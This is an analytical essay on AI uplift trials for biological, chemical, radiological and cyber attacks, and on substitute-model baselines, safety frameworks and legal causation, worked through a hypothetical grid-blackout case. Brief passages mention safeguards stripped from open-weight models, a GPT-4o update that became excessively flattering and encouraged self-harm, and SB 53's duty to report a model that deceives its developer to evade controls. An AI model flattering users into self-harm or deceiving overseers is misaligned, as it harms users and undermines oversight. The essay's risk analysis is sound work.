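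By 2025 some results looked different. Anthropic ran trials with 8 to 10 people per condition and reported an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), these results contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safety rules.

A plan is of little use to someone who cannot carry it out, so uplift studies can also measure whether AI helps people do laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to complete a harmless three-day procedure. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model finished at the first attempt, compared with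 one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favor about 26% of the time. The researchers also briefly helped anyone who got stuck, which probably made the comparison less clear.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They would prefer detailed observations of where participants get stuck and how the model helps them continue. An investigator could look for the same sticking points in an attacker's chat logs. But such observations cannot put an upper limit on how much a model helps, and a developer needs such a limit to decide whether to release the model.

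Hong and colleagues tested for a statistically significant effect in an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the funders. Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that used harmless materials and together imitated the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The relative risk was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

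The trial as a whole was less negative than those figures. In the cell culture task, where participants had to keep a line of cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control arm, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI arm was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. But both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

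In the same month, Zhang's team published a seemingly opposite result. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, in some cases for up to 13 hours. The models were from the same generation as those in Hong's trial. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and more than 17% with it, and the novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four sets of questions that had expert scores.

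The two results are compatible, because answering questions about laboratory work and doing it are different skills. One of Zhang's tasks also shows how much uplift depends on people's other resources. On a long virology problem, the researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper. The group without AI scored 58% and the group with AI scored 53%, so the uplift disappeared. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper spared both groups the work a model would have helped with most, although the task also had technical problems.

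Gupta's study, published in July 2026, was much larger, with 527 participants. They wrote attack plans with or without an unreleased model. One group planned for a day without the model and then revised their plans with it on a second day. A second group never used it, and a third used it from the start. This design separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one. To count as "material", an effect on some measure had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, for both kinds of help.

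Only the radiological plans met that standard. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of biological cases and 69% of chemical ones, yet the researchers found no material uplift in either field. A model can evidently explain a subject as well as an expert without improving people's plans by much. But nobody revised a plan for a second day without the model, so some of the improvement from revision may have come from the extra four hours.

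Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the most recent of these trials. Before releasing Beam, an open-weight model, the company had ten novices use it for five hours to plan a dangerous piece of laboratory work. Ten others used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. The Beam group's mean score was 0.4 and the Kimi group's was 6.6. But nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

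Reflection AI concluded that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 gives novices material uplift. The low scores make that plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it because nobody attempted the task without AI. It could only test whether Beam helped more than Kimi K3, and it provides little evidence of that because so few scores were above zero.

All of this concerns weapons, but the grid case requires evidence about hacking. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) examines how AI helps a novice in capture-the-flag contests, where players break into practice systems. It compares the novice's performance with benchmarks set by people who attempted a national challenge. Those people may differ from the novice in talent and experience, not only in tools, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of AI.

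Researchers also test models on simulated networks without human participants. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) bases part of its estimate of cyber risk on a test in which AI agents work through a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Such tests are increasingly relevant as models do more of the work themselves. They measure what a model can do, but a necessity test also requires knowing what the attackers could have done without the model.

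### One result as an attributable fraction

The cell culture result is the easiest to convert into an attributable fraction. The relative risk was 1.246, with a confidence interval from 0.971 to 1.619. Subtracting 1 and dividing by the relative risk gives an attributable fraction of 0.20, and the same calculation for the ends of the interval gives −0.03 and 0.38. So of the 53 people who succeeded with AI, we would expect about 43 to have succeeded without it, which leaves about 10 excess successes. The data are also compatible with AI having slightly reduced the number of successes, and with about 20 excess successes.

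In the trial, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% succeeded without it. The probability that a successful AI user would have failed without AI is called the probability of necessity. Tian and Pearl's bounds put it between 0.20 and 0.65 for these rates, before allowing for sampling error. A court that had only this trial could not say whether a particular successful user would more likely than not have failed without AI.

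The formula works only with a relative risk, and researchers often publish other ratios that look similar. Zhang's team reported that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", but this is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure. An odds ratio is close to the relative risk when success is rare, but it can be much larger when success is common. The odds ratio for the cell culture task is about 1.79, and using it in the formula would give 0.44 instead of 0.20. A ratio of average scores does not work either, because someone can double their score on a plan and still have no chance of carrying it out.

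The figure of 0.20 applies to novices in Boston who had eight weeks to keep cells alive with the help of models from the summer of 2025. It is not the probability that a biological attack needed AI, and it is even less relevant to whether a blackout did. Estimating either probability from it requires several further assumptions, each of them doubtful.

### From the task to the attack

A proxy task covers only part of an attack. Anterola and colleagues treat an attack as a series of stages that must all succeed, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose an attack on a grid has five stages and a team has a 50% chance of success at each. The whole attack then succeeds about 3% of the time. If model A raises the chance at one stage by a quarter, from 50% to 62.5%, and changes nothing else, the chance for the whole attack also rises by a quarter, to about 4%.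 The attributable fraction is 0.20 for both the stage and the whole attack.

But if A helps equally at all five stages, the effects multiply, so the relative risk for the whole attack is 1.25 to the fifth power, or about 3, and the attributable fraction is 0.67. If A helps at one stage but increases the chance of detection at another, the two effects might cancel out. Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities from a trial of one stage.

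The stages may not be independent either, because the people who get through the first stage only because of a model may be the most likely to fail at the second. In Hong's trial, the AI arm had a higher success rate on two of the three core tasks, yet slightly fewer of its members completed all three. The numbers are too small to determine why. When Anterola's team applied their method to biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any numerical threshold.

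Written plans cover every stage of an attack, but experts have to guess whether they would work. The experts in Gupta's study estimated that the radiological plans written with the model had, on average, about a 21% chance of causing mass casualties. The same paper cites a database of 42 real radiological plots. Only three got as far as using the material, and none caused 100 or more casualties. The more likely explanation for the difference is that experts reading a plan underestimate how many things go wrong, though the real plotters may have been less capable than students with a good model.

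Volunteers also differ from attackers. They work to a timetable and have no stake in the harm, and Hong's participants could not study at home or email a friend for advice. Real attackers may have money, accomplices and months to work. These advantages would raise the success rate both with and without AI, so a trial could overestimate or underestimate the uplift from AI.

The time limit matters especially for necessity. People with AI completed the cell culture task about six days sooner on average. A participant who would have succeeded without AI in the ninth week counts as a failure in an eight-week trial, so some of the apparent excess may only reflect faster work. A similar attacker with no deadline would have succeeded without AI, but later, as in V2.

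Trials measure the effect of having access to a model, and not everyone with access uses it. Some of Hong's participants barely used the models, while the heaviest user generated 1.4 million tokens (short pieces of text). The results of such trials are therefore weak evidence about an attacker who is known to have relied on a model every day. Zhang's team found that the models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so novices who delegated more of the work might have done better. In Hong's trial, however, heavier use did not clearly predict success.

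When Hong's team asked participants whether AI helped or would have helped them, their answers changed between the second week and the eighth. People with AI became less confident that it was helping, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped. An investigator should therefore be careful with an arrested attacker's opinion about whether they needed the AI, even if the attacker is being honest.

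### Zeros and small samples

When most participants score zero, the result depends on a few people. Without the one user who scored 56, the Kimi group's average would have fallen from 6.6 to about 1. Such outliers matter because a catastrophe requires only one capable attacker, and the average novice was never likely to cause one. A developer should want to know whether that user was unusually skilled, lucky or good at using the model, but ten people per arm are too few to determine this.

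Choosing a task of the right difficulty is hard. Romero-Severson's team recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, since an easier one leaves little room for improvement. But a task can also be too hard even with AI, as in Hong's trial. The researchers chose the number of participants expecting 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks. About 6% of each arm did, so the trial had far less statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect of a given size) than planned.

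Hong's team calculated that, with those rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Even if a model had nearly doubled the number of novices who finished, the trial would probably have shown no statistically significant effect.

Disasters involve much lower probabilities. Suppose 1,000 teams attack power grids, and a model raises each team's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. This would cause two more disasters on average, but a trial the size of Hong's would record no successes in either arm about three times out of four. A trial needs about 2,300 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting even a rise from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, it needs about 23,500 in each arm.

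Researchers can get a more precise estimate from a small trial by using an easier task, recording partial progress or pooling several tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled their tasks after the fact and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the best single summary of their data, but the extra precision depends on assuming that the tasks have something in common, and it is less useful the more those tasks differ from a real attack.

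### Moving models and leaking control groups

A laboratory trial takes months, and the models change before the results are published. The last session of Hong's trial was in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. Two new models became available during the trial, one of them four days before it ended. Hong's team warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

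The model in a trial may also differ from the public version. Hong's participants used models without the usual safety classifiers, so the trial shows what people could do if those filters failed. After Gupta's team found the radiological uplift, the developer retrained the model and updated its filters, and the results of repeat tests no longer crossed the thresholds.

Some control participants may secretly use AI, which makes a model look less useful than it is. If the true success rates are 20% with AI and 10% without it, and one control participant in ten secretly uses it, the control arm's rate rises to 11% and the attributable fraction falls from 0.50 to 0.45. In Hong's trial, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm admitted to occasionally using AI, and leaving them out did not change any conclusion. Zhang's team could track AI use only on their own platform. They argue that most participants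 in the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because their pay was hourly and did not depend on their scores.

An opposite bias may exaggerate the uplift. Participants know which arm they are in, because a chatbot has no placebo, and those who know they are missing the useful tool may give up sooner.

### What the results permit

A null result, meaning no significant difference, can still put an upper limit on the likely size of an effect. Hong's main result suggests that models from mid-2025 did not make novices more than about 2.6 times as likely to complete those tasks in eight weeks. This is useful to a developer who feared a tenfold increase. It does not show that the effect was zero, and it provides no evidence about experts or later models.

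A null result is even weaker evidence that a particular success did not need the model. Suppose Hong's completion rates of 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it were exactly right. The four people who finished with AI might all have finished without it, or all four might have needed it while using it kept about five others from finishing. Both cases produce the same rates, so the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a larger trial with the same rates would not narrow that range.

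The second story is extreme, but models do sometimes make people's work worse. In at least one of the fields that Gupta's team studied, the model improved people's work on one task, either writing a plan or revising one, and worsened it on the other. Both effects were significant.

A positive result supports the general causal claim that a model of this kind can help people like these with a task like this. If the trial was randomized and had no serious leaks, its attributable fraction is also a lower bound on the probability that a successful participant needed the model. To apply that figure to the grid case, the families would have to show that the attackers resembled the participants, that the task resembled the attack, and that the attackers used model A.

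Even then, the trial would not separate V1 from V2. If it compared A with the ordinary internet, neither arm would include model B, so the result would be the same whether or not the attackers could have used B instead. A relative risk of 10 would be strong evidence that they needed something better than a search engine, but not that they needed A in particular.

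## Substitute tools and the choice of baseline

A developer whose model helped with an attack has an obvious defense, which is that the attackers could have used something else. In the grid case, this substitution argument has four steps:

1. The attackers could have used model B instead of model A.
2. So without A, they would have caused the same harm.
3. So A was not necessary for the harm.
4. So A's developer need not restrict A or answer for the deaths.

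Step 2 does not follow from step 1, because people who could switch often don't. In 1980, West Germany began fining motorcyclists on the spot for riding without a helmet, so anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse and had no helmet risked being stopped. Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott found in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (1989) that motorcycle thefts fell by about two-thirds in six years, while car thefts rose only slightly. A team that has spent months planning to attack a power grid is more determined than an impulsive thief, and so more likely to switch. But A's developer would need evidence that the team was likely to switch to B, as well as evidence that B existed.

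Step 3 follows from step 2 as long as the harm is defined as "a deadly blackout that winter" and not as the blackout of one particular night.

Step 4 claims both that the developer need not answer for the deaths and that it need not restrict A. The first claim is weak, since A's help is a cause in V2 under NESS and the other repaired tests. A getaway driver is just as responsible even if another driver was willing to do the job. The second claim is more plausible, because if withholding A would save nobody, the main effect would be to inconvenience people who use it for ordinary work.

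Bernard Williams described a similar choice in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, can take a job in a weapons laboratory. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it, so George would apparently do more good by accepting. AI developers reason in the same way when they defend a release by saying they are more careful than their rivals. But George keeps the other chemist out by filling the only vacancy, whereas releasing A leaves B available. A's release reduces harm only if it draws attackers away from B and A's developer then catches them.

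### Marginal risk

The best version of the substitution argument comes from the debate about open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging these models by their marginal risk, which is how much they add to the risk of deliberate misuse already posed by closed models or older technologies such as web search.

Their method has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and who might carry it out, then describes the existing risk, and then the existing defenses. The analyst next looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defenses could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Defenses matter because a model can make an attack easier without making it more likely to succeed. For example, an email filter may catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model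 wrote it.

This improves on the simple argument because the analyst has to investigate what a model adds instead of assuming that a substitute makes it harmless. Kapoor and colleagues applied their method to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six of them incomplete. They concluded only that none of the six showed by itself that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong.

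The method can also count against open models. Kapoor's team found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images, because people can adapt an open model to depict a particular victim, and amateurs can use the adapted model far more easily than Photoshop. They found low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. The second finding assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, an assumption that looks much less safe since OpenAI's findings about Astra.

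Kapoor and colleagues warned that their method was not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. It does not weigh marginal risk against the benefits of release, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

Developers have nevertheless used marginal risk to help justify releases. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues compared a worst-case version of it with rival models (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The worst-case version scored about 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 on one set of outside biology tests. They concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities already available but did not substantially advance them, and this contributed to the decision to release it.

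Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with open-weight rivals in their ordinary form, which made the comparison conservative. They also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that did not refuse harmful requests. The public could not use that version, although it may approximate what attackers could get from o3 by evading its safeguards. The o3 result therefore supports the claim that gpt-oss was below OpenAI's danger threshold more strongly than the claim that attackers already had a substitute. Reflection AI later applied the same reasoning in a trial of Beam against Kimi K3, which used human participants instead of test scores.

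In November 2026, the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organization Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which also relies on marginal risk. It recommends adjusting precautions to how an open-weight model compares with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only light measures.

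However, closed models are a questionable baseline for misuse. If a closed model's filters are effective, attackers can't substitute it for an equally capable model that they can run without filters. An open-weight release that only matches closed models could therefore give attackers help they could not get before. Tse and colleagues partly allow for this by recommending that an open-weight model count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

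### Discounting for substitutes

The harm that withholding a model would prevent depends both on how many attackers needed AI and on how many would have switched to another model. Let PN be the probability of necessity for attackers who used A, with the ordinary internet as the baseline. Let *s* be the share of the attackers who needed help who would have found an equal substitute. The share of successful attacks that withholding A would have prevented is then

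PN × (1 − *s*)

Suppose 1,000 attacks succeed with model A, and the probability of necessity (PN) is 0.75 when the baseline is no model at all. Then 750 of those attacks would have failed without any model. If 90% of the 750 would have succeeded with another model (*s* = 0.9), withholding A would have prevented only 75. Changing the baseline from no model to the other available models therefore lowers the preventable share from 0.75 to 0.075.

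An analyst who knows only how many of A's users would switch cannot calculate exactly how many attacks withholding A would prevent. If 90 of the 100 teams would switch, the other 10 might all be among the 75 that needed help, in which case withholding A would prevent 10 attacks, or all among the 25 that did not, in which case it would prevent none. The true figure is probably nearer 10, because beginners need the most help and are also the least able to set up a different model.

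The formula also assumes that the substitute is just as good. If B would have been enough for only half of the teams that switched to it, the preventable share would be 0.75 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.41. Small differences in capability between models can therefore change the preventable share a good deal if they determine whether an attack succeeds.

For a single attack, *s* is the probability that these attackers would have succeeded with a substitute, assuming that they needed help. When PN is 0.75, the deaths more likely than not depended on A only if *s* is below one-third. Even if nobody could have succeeded without AI, so that PN is 1, an even chance of success with a substitute would defeat the claim that A was more likely than not necessary.

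A small preventable share can still mean many deaths. If attackers use A to cause 20 blackouts like the one in the grid case, they kill 1,200 people. Withholding A would prevent 7.5% of those deaths on average, or 90, which is above SB 53's death threshold for a single catastrophic incident.

### What stops people from switching

Sometimes an equal substitute does not exist yet. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also puts the gap at less than a year. When a closed model gains a dangerous new ability, *s* may therefore start low and rise over the following months. With PN at 0.75, withholding the model would prevent 67.5% of successful attacks while *s* is 0.1 but only 7.5% once *s* reaches 0.9.

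A delay can also save lives by itself. Operators can use the time to repair flaws, and an attack delayed from January to May may cut off the power without anyone freezing to death. In V2 the delay is only a week, which is probably too short for repairs or a change of season.

Cost and lack of skill stop some attackers from switching to an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues note that running and adapting the largest of these models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk is greatest from well-resourced groups. But one skilled group can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version. A beginner then needs much less skill to switch, though running a very large model may still be expensive.

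A model that refuses to help is not an equal substitute. If B were a closed model with good filters, many of A's users might get no further with it than with a manual. Refusals are a much weaker obstacle if B is open-weight, because users can train them away. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Attackers who switch between models that run on companies' own servers also give each company a chance to notice them. If each company has a 20% chance of detecting and stopping an attacker, and these chances are independent, the attacker has about a 51% chance of getting past three companies. But someone who runs B at home avoids this kind of detection. A single capable open-weight model can therefore raise *s* for every other model.

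### When every developer can point to another

Suppose ten companies offer models as good as A, and any attacker who cannot use one will succeed with another. Then *s* is 1 for every model, and withholding just one of them would prevent no attacks. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model was unnecessary. But if PN is still 0.75, withholding all ten would prevent 75% of the successful attacks.

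One reply is to test the models together by removing every model that could have given the same help. In V2, the blackout does not happen if both A and B are removed. The group should be no larger than necessary, to exclude irrelevant factors such as Wright's song in the control room.

Nobody ran B, so belonging to this group does not make it a cause of the 60 deaths. The result shows what a rule covering both models would have achieved. This helps a regulator considering such a rule, but not a court deciding whether B's developer owes damages.

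The group should contain only models that the same decision could restrict. A legislature can make rules for every developer in its territory, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. If B is such a model, testing A and B together overstates what a rule adopted today would achieve, though it may correctly describe what an earlier rule could have prevented.

One developer cannot achieve the group result alone. If A's developer holds back and the others do not, it loses customers and may save nobody. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that competitive and geopolitical pressures discourage restraint by a single developer. These pressures give developers good reason to seek common rules and are a poor argument for having none. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president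 Greg Brockman proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

### The rising baseline

Each release also changes the baseline for the next one. Suppose 2% of attacks succeed without AI, and a regulator allows any model that raises the success rate by no more than one percentage point above the rate with the best tool already available. Ten models pass in turn, each adding one point, and the rate reaches 12%, six times the original. The tenth model's attributable fraction is 1/12, or about 0.08, but the fraction for all ten together is 10/12, or about 0.83.

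The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this problem "risk creep", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains a similar warning. An advantage of 3 to 5 points, as in the comparison of gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, may be acceptable in one release, but five releases in a row with similar gains would add 15 to 25 points. Test scores don't measure attack success rates, so the danger might grow faster or more slowly than the scores.

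Open-weight releases raise the baseline permanently. When testers found in 2025 that an update had made OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm, the company restored an earlier version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss, whose larger version had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. One careless open-weight release can therefore give every later developer a substitute to cite.

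A regulator could prevent this drift by fixing the baseline at the tools available before the first release. The second model in the example would then exceed the one-point limit. But the Frontier Model Forum argues that a fixed standard could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

A frozen baseline also gives a misleading estimate of the effect of blocking one model. Against that baseline, the tenth model appears to raise the rate from 2% to 12%, but blocking it would only hold the rate to 11%. A frozen baseline is therefore better for deciding whether AI models as a whole have become too dangerous, while a current baseline is better for estimating the effect of blocking one more.

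Another reply is to count a substitute only if its safeguards are comparable. In V2, attackers can run B without a filter, so A's developer could not use B as an excuse, and A's help would count as necessary. This is a poor way to predict what attackers would do without A, because they would turn to badly protected models. It makes more sense as a rule about how developers ought to behave, like negligence law's comparison with a reasonable developer.

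The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has a related rule that lets developers do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. They must know the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A's developer therefore could not use B as the reference model just because attackers could download it.

### The baselines in force

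Companies and legislators have chosen different baselines, so the same facts can lead to different results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses a fixed baseline to decide which risks matter and a more flexible rule for safeguards. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI treats a model's capability as "High" if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared.

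The framework tracks an area of risk only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the harm is "net new". A harm is net new if it could not be caused with existing tools and without frontier AI at the same scale, at the same cost, or by the same kind of attacker. The framework again gives 2021 as a possible cutoff date for existing tools. If the attackers in V2 could not have succeeded with the tools of 2021, the blackout is net new whether or not B exists.

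OpenAI defines the highest level of hacking capability, "Critical", only by what a model can do. Astra would therefore have received that rating even if a rival had already released an equally capable model.

Rivals do matter when the company decides what safeguards to require. The marginal-risk clause applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI can then adjust its own requirements, but only if it:

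- rigorously confirms that the release has happened;
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledges the change publicly;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support this.

If A were an OpenAI model, the last condition would offer little protection in V2, because almost any safeguard is better than none. The condition about overall risk matters more, but the company could try to meet it with the substitution argument, claiming that weaker filters on A would not raise the risk by much because the attackers would otherwise switch to B.

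The clause limits a race to the bottom. If two companies followed it, each could relax its safeguards only while staying stricter than the other, so they could not take turns undercutting each other. But both could still lower their safeguards toward the level of a third company that had no such rule.

The April 2025 version of the framework still seems to be in force. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, but linked to the announcement of the 2025 version when it rated Astra on September 1, and does not appear to have published a replacement since.

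Meta changed its baseline when it revised its framework. In the earlier version, Meta (2025) called an outcome net new if nobody could achieve it "with existing tools and resources". The Frontier Model Forum understood those resources to include other companies' frontier models. On that reading, the blackout in V2 would not be net new, because the attackers could have achieved it with B.

The second version of Meta's framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds the words "but without access to general-purpose AI". This excludes B from the comparison and makes the outcome net new. In effect, Meta now tests all general-purpose models as a group, at least when it decides which outcomes its framework covers. B might still matter later, because one route to Meta's highest risk rating requires that a model "uniquely enable" an attack.

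If someone published a detailed manual on grid control systems in 2025, Meta's new baseline would count it as an existing tool, but a strict baseline fixed at 2021 would not. Meta's version is better at isolating what AI has added, while a fixed date also captures increases in danger from other sources.

California's SB 53 makes a similar distinction between AI and other sources. In AGORA's copy of the act, "catastrophic risk" excludes risk from information that a model outputs if a substantially similar version is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model (a general model trained on broad data). A's developer could therefore cite a published manual to claim this exclusion, but could not cite B.

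For information from such sources, the statute requires only the first step of the substitution argument, so A's developer would not have to show that the attackers would have found the manual or understood it. But the exclusion covers only information, so it would not protect the developer if the model broke into the grid itself. The words "substantially similar form" also leave room for dispute if A assembled a working plan from facts scattered across 50 papers.

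Other companies used their own baselines when the Frontier Model Forum surveyed its members in June 2025. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial risk assessments and had a clause about rivals that closely resembled OpenAI's clause. Microsoft measured what a model added to the tools and information currently available, including open-weight models. Google reserved the right to make some of its protections depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

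| Rule | What the comparison world contains | Can A's developer point to B in V2? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "net new" criterion | Existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI | No |
| OpenAI's marginal-risk clause | Rivals' current models | Yes, if the conditions are met |
| Meta's first "net new" criterion | All existing tools and resources | Yes |
| Meta's revised "net new" criterion | Current tools without general-purpose AI | No |
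| SB 53's exclusion | Public information from sources other than foundation models | No |
| Microsoft's framework (June 2025) | Current tools, including open-weight models | Yes |

The Frontier Model Forum considers the choice of baseline an open question. As one approach, it suggests that developers commit to safeguards at least as strict as the current industry standard and share enough information to make this possible. That would stop one company from falling behind the others, but the commitment would weaken if safeguards weakened across the industry.

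## Material contribution and other standards weaker than necessity

A developer can escape a rule by pointing to another model only if the rule requires that the harm needed its own. Many laws and company policies require less. Five standards cover most of them, from strictest to loosest:

1. Unique enablement: nothing else available could have done what the model did.
2. But-for causation: the harm would not have occurred without the model.
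3. Substantial factor: the model was an important enough part of what brought the harm about, in the judgement of a court or jury.
4. Material contribution: the model played more than a trivial part.
5. Foreseeable risk: the developer could have foreseen that such a model might help cause such a harm, and nobody has to find that it did.

| Standard | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 | Model B in V2, which nobody ran |
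|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique enablement | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| But-for causation | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Substantial factor | Met | Disputed | Met | Disputed | Not met |
| Material contribution | Met | Met | Met | Met | Not met |
| Foreseeable risk | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |

The first two rows match, but the two standards can give different results. Suppose a rival model could have given the same help as A, but the attackers had never heard of it and would have given up without A. A's help then passes the but-for test, but A did not uniquely enable the attack.

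Some entries are disputed because courts use "substantial factor" in more than one way. California's standard jury instruction counts anything a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, unless remote or trivial. But the instruction usually adds that conduct does not count if the same harm would have occurred without it, which brings back the but-for test. Judges omit that sentence when two causes were each sufficient, so both attacks in V3 qualify. In V2 the sentence would clear A's developer, although courts often hold a party liable for harm it actually did even if an unused backup would have caused the same harm. In V4 a jury might or might not consider one model of the five a substantial factor.

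Only the loosest standard covers B in V2. A duty to test a model before release is of this kind, as is one of the reporting duties in California's SB 53. Even if nobody has been hurt, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

### Criminal courts and the but-for test

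In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that a federal drug law setting a 20-year minimum sentence if death "results from" the drug requires but-for causation. Joshua Banka had died after a binge on several drugs, including heroin that Marcus Burrage had sold him. Two experts testified that the heroin had contributed to Banka's death, but neither could say that he would have lived without it, so the Court ruled for Burrage. Justice Scalia compared a home run that decides a 1–0 baseball game with an early home run in a game won 5–2, which does not decide the result.

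The government had proposed a weaker test, under which a drug need only contribute to a mixture that was itself a but-for cause of death. All five models in V4 would meet that test, since the five together were necessary for the blackout. The Court found the test too vague. The government wanted to exclude contributions that were "too insubstantial" but could not specify how large a contribution had to be. One expert had testified only that death would have been much less likely without the heroin, and Scalia asked whether making death 50% more likely would be enough. That increase gives an attributable fraction of one-third, which is too low even for a civil claim under the doubling rule.

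Under this reasoning, A's help counts as a cause in V1 but not in V2 or V4. The Court left cases like V3 open, because nobody had testified that the heroin alone would have killed Banka. Some states have their own rules for concurrent causes. In Arkansas, for example, a defendant's act doesn't count as a cause if it was clearly insufficient to produce the result and another cause was clearly sufficient. That rule would not excuse A's team in V3, because its attack was sufficient, but it probably would in V4 if the court treated the other four models as one cause.

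The decision may have changed less than its wording suggests. *When Cause-in-Fact Is, in Fact, Not the Solution* (Weinstein, 2019) argues that the decision failed to narrow the reach of the sentencing rule.

### Bonnington, Fairchild and the British exceptions

British courts relaxed the but-for test for industrial diseases. In *Bonnington Castings Ltd v Wardlaw* (1956), a foundry worker developed a lung disease from silica dust. Most of the dust came from pneumatic hammers, for which his employer was not at fault. The rest came from badly maintained grinders. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the employer liable because the grinder dust had materially contributed to the disease. Lord Reid treated any contribution as material unless it was negligible.

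The court later explained in *McGhee v National Coal Board* that the dust from the grinders had not been enough to cause the disease by itself. *Bonnington* is therefore a close parallel to V4, where no single model could black out the grid. But dust accumulates in the lungs and usually makes the disease worse, while a blackout either happens or does not. English lawyers still disagree about how far the rule extends to harms that do not vary in degree.

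A defendant found to have materially contributed to a harm is not always liable for the whole loss. The worker in *Holtby v Brigham & Cowan (Hull) Ltd* (2000) had asbestosis, a disease that worsens with exposure, after working for several employers. He sued one of them, and the Court of Appeal upheld an award of 75% of his damages.

*Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) went further. Several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer it causes. Medical experts could not determine whose asbestos was responsible, so no worker could prove that any one employer had contributed. The House of Lords allowed the claims because each employer had materially increased the risk. In 2006 the same court limited each employer's liability to its share of that risk, but Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma within months.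 The UK Supreme Court later said the rule covers anyone who wrongfully exposed the victim to a significant quantity of asbestos dust.

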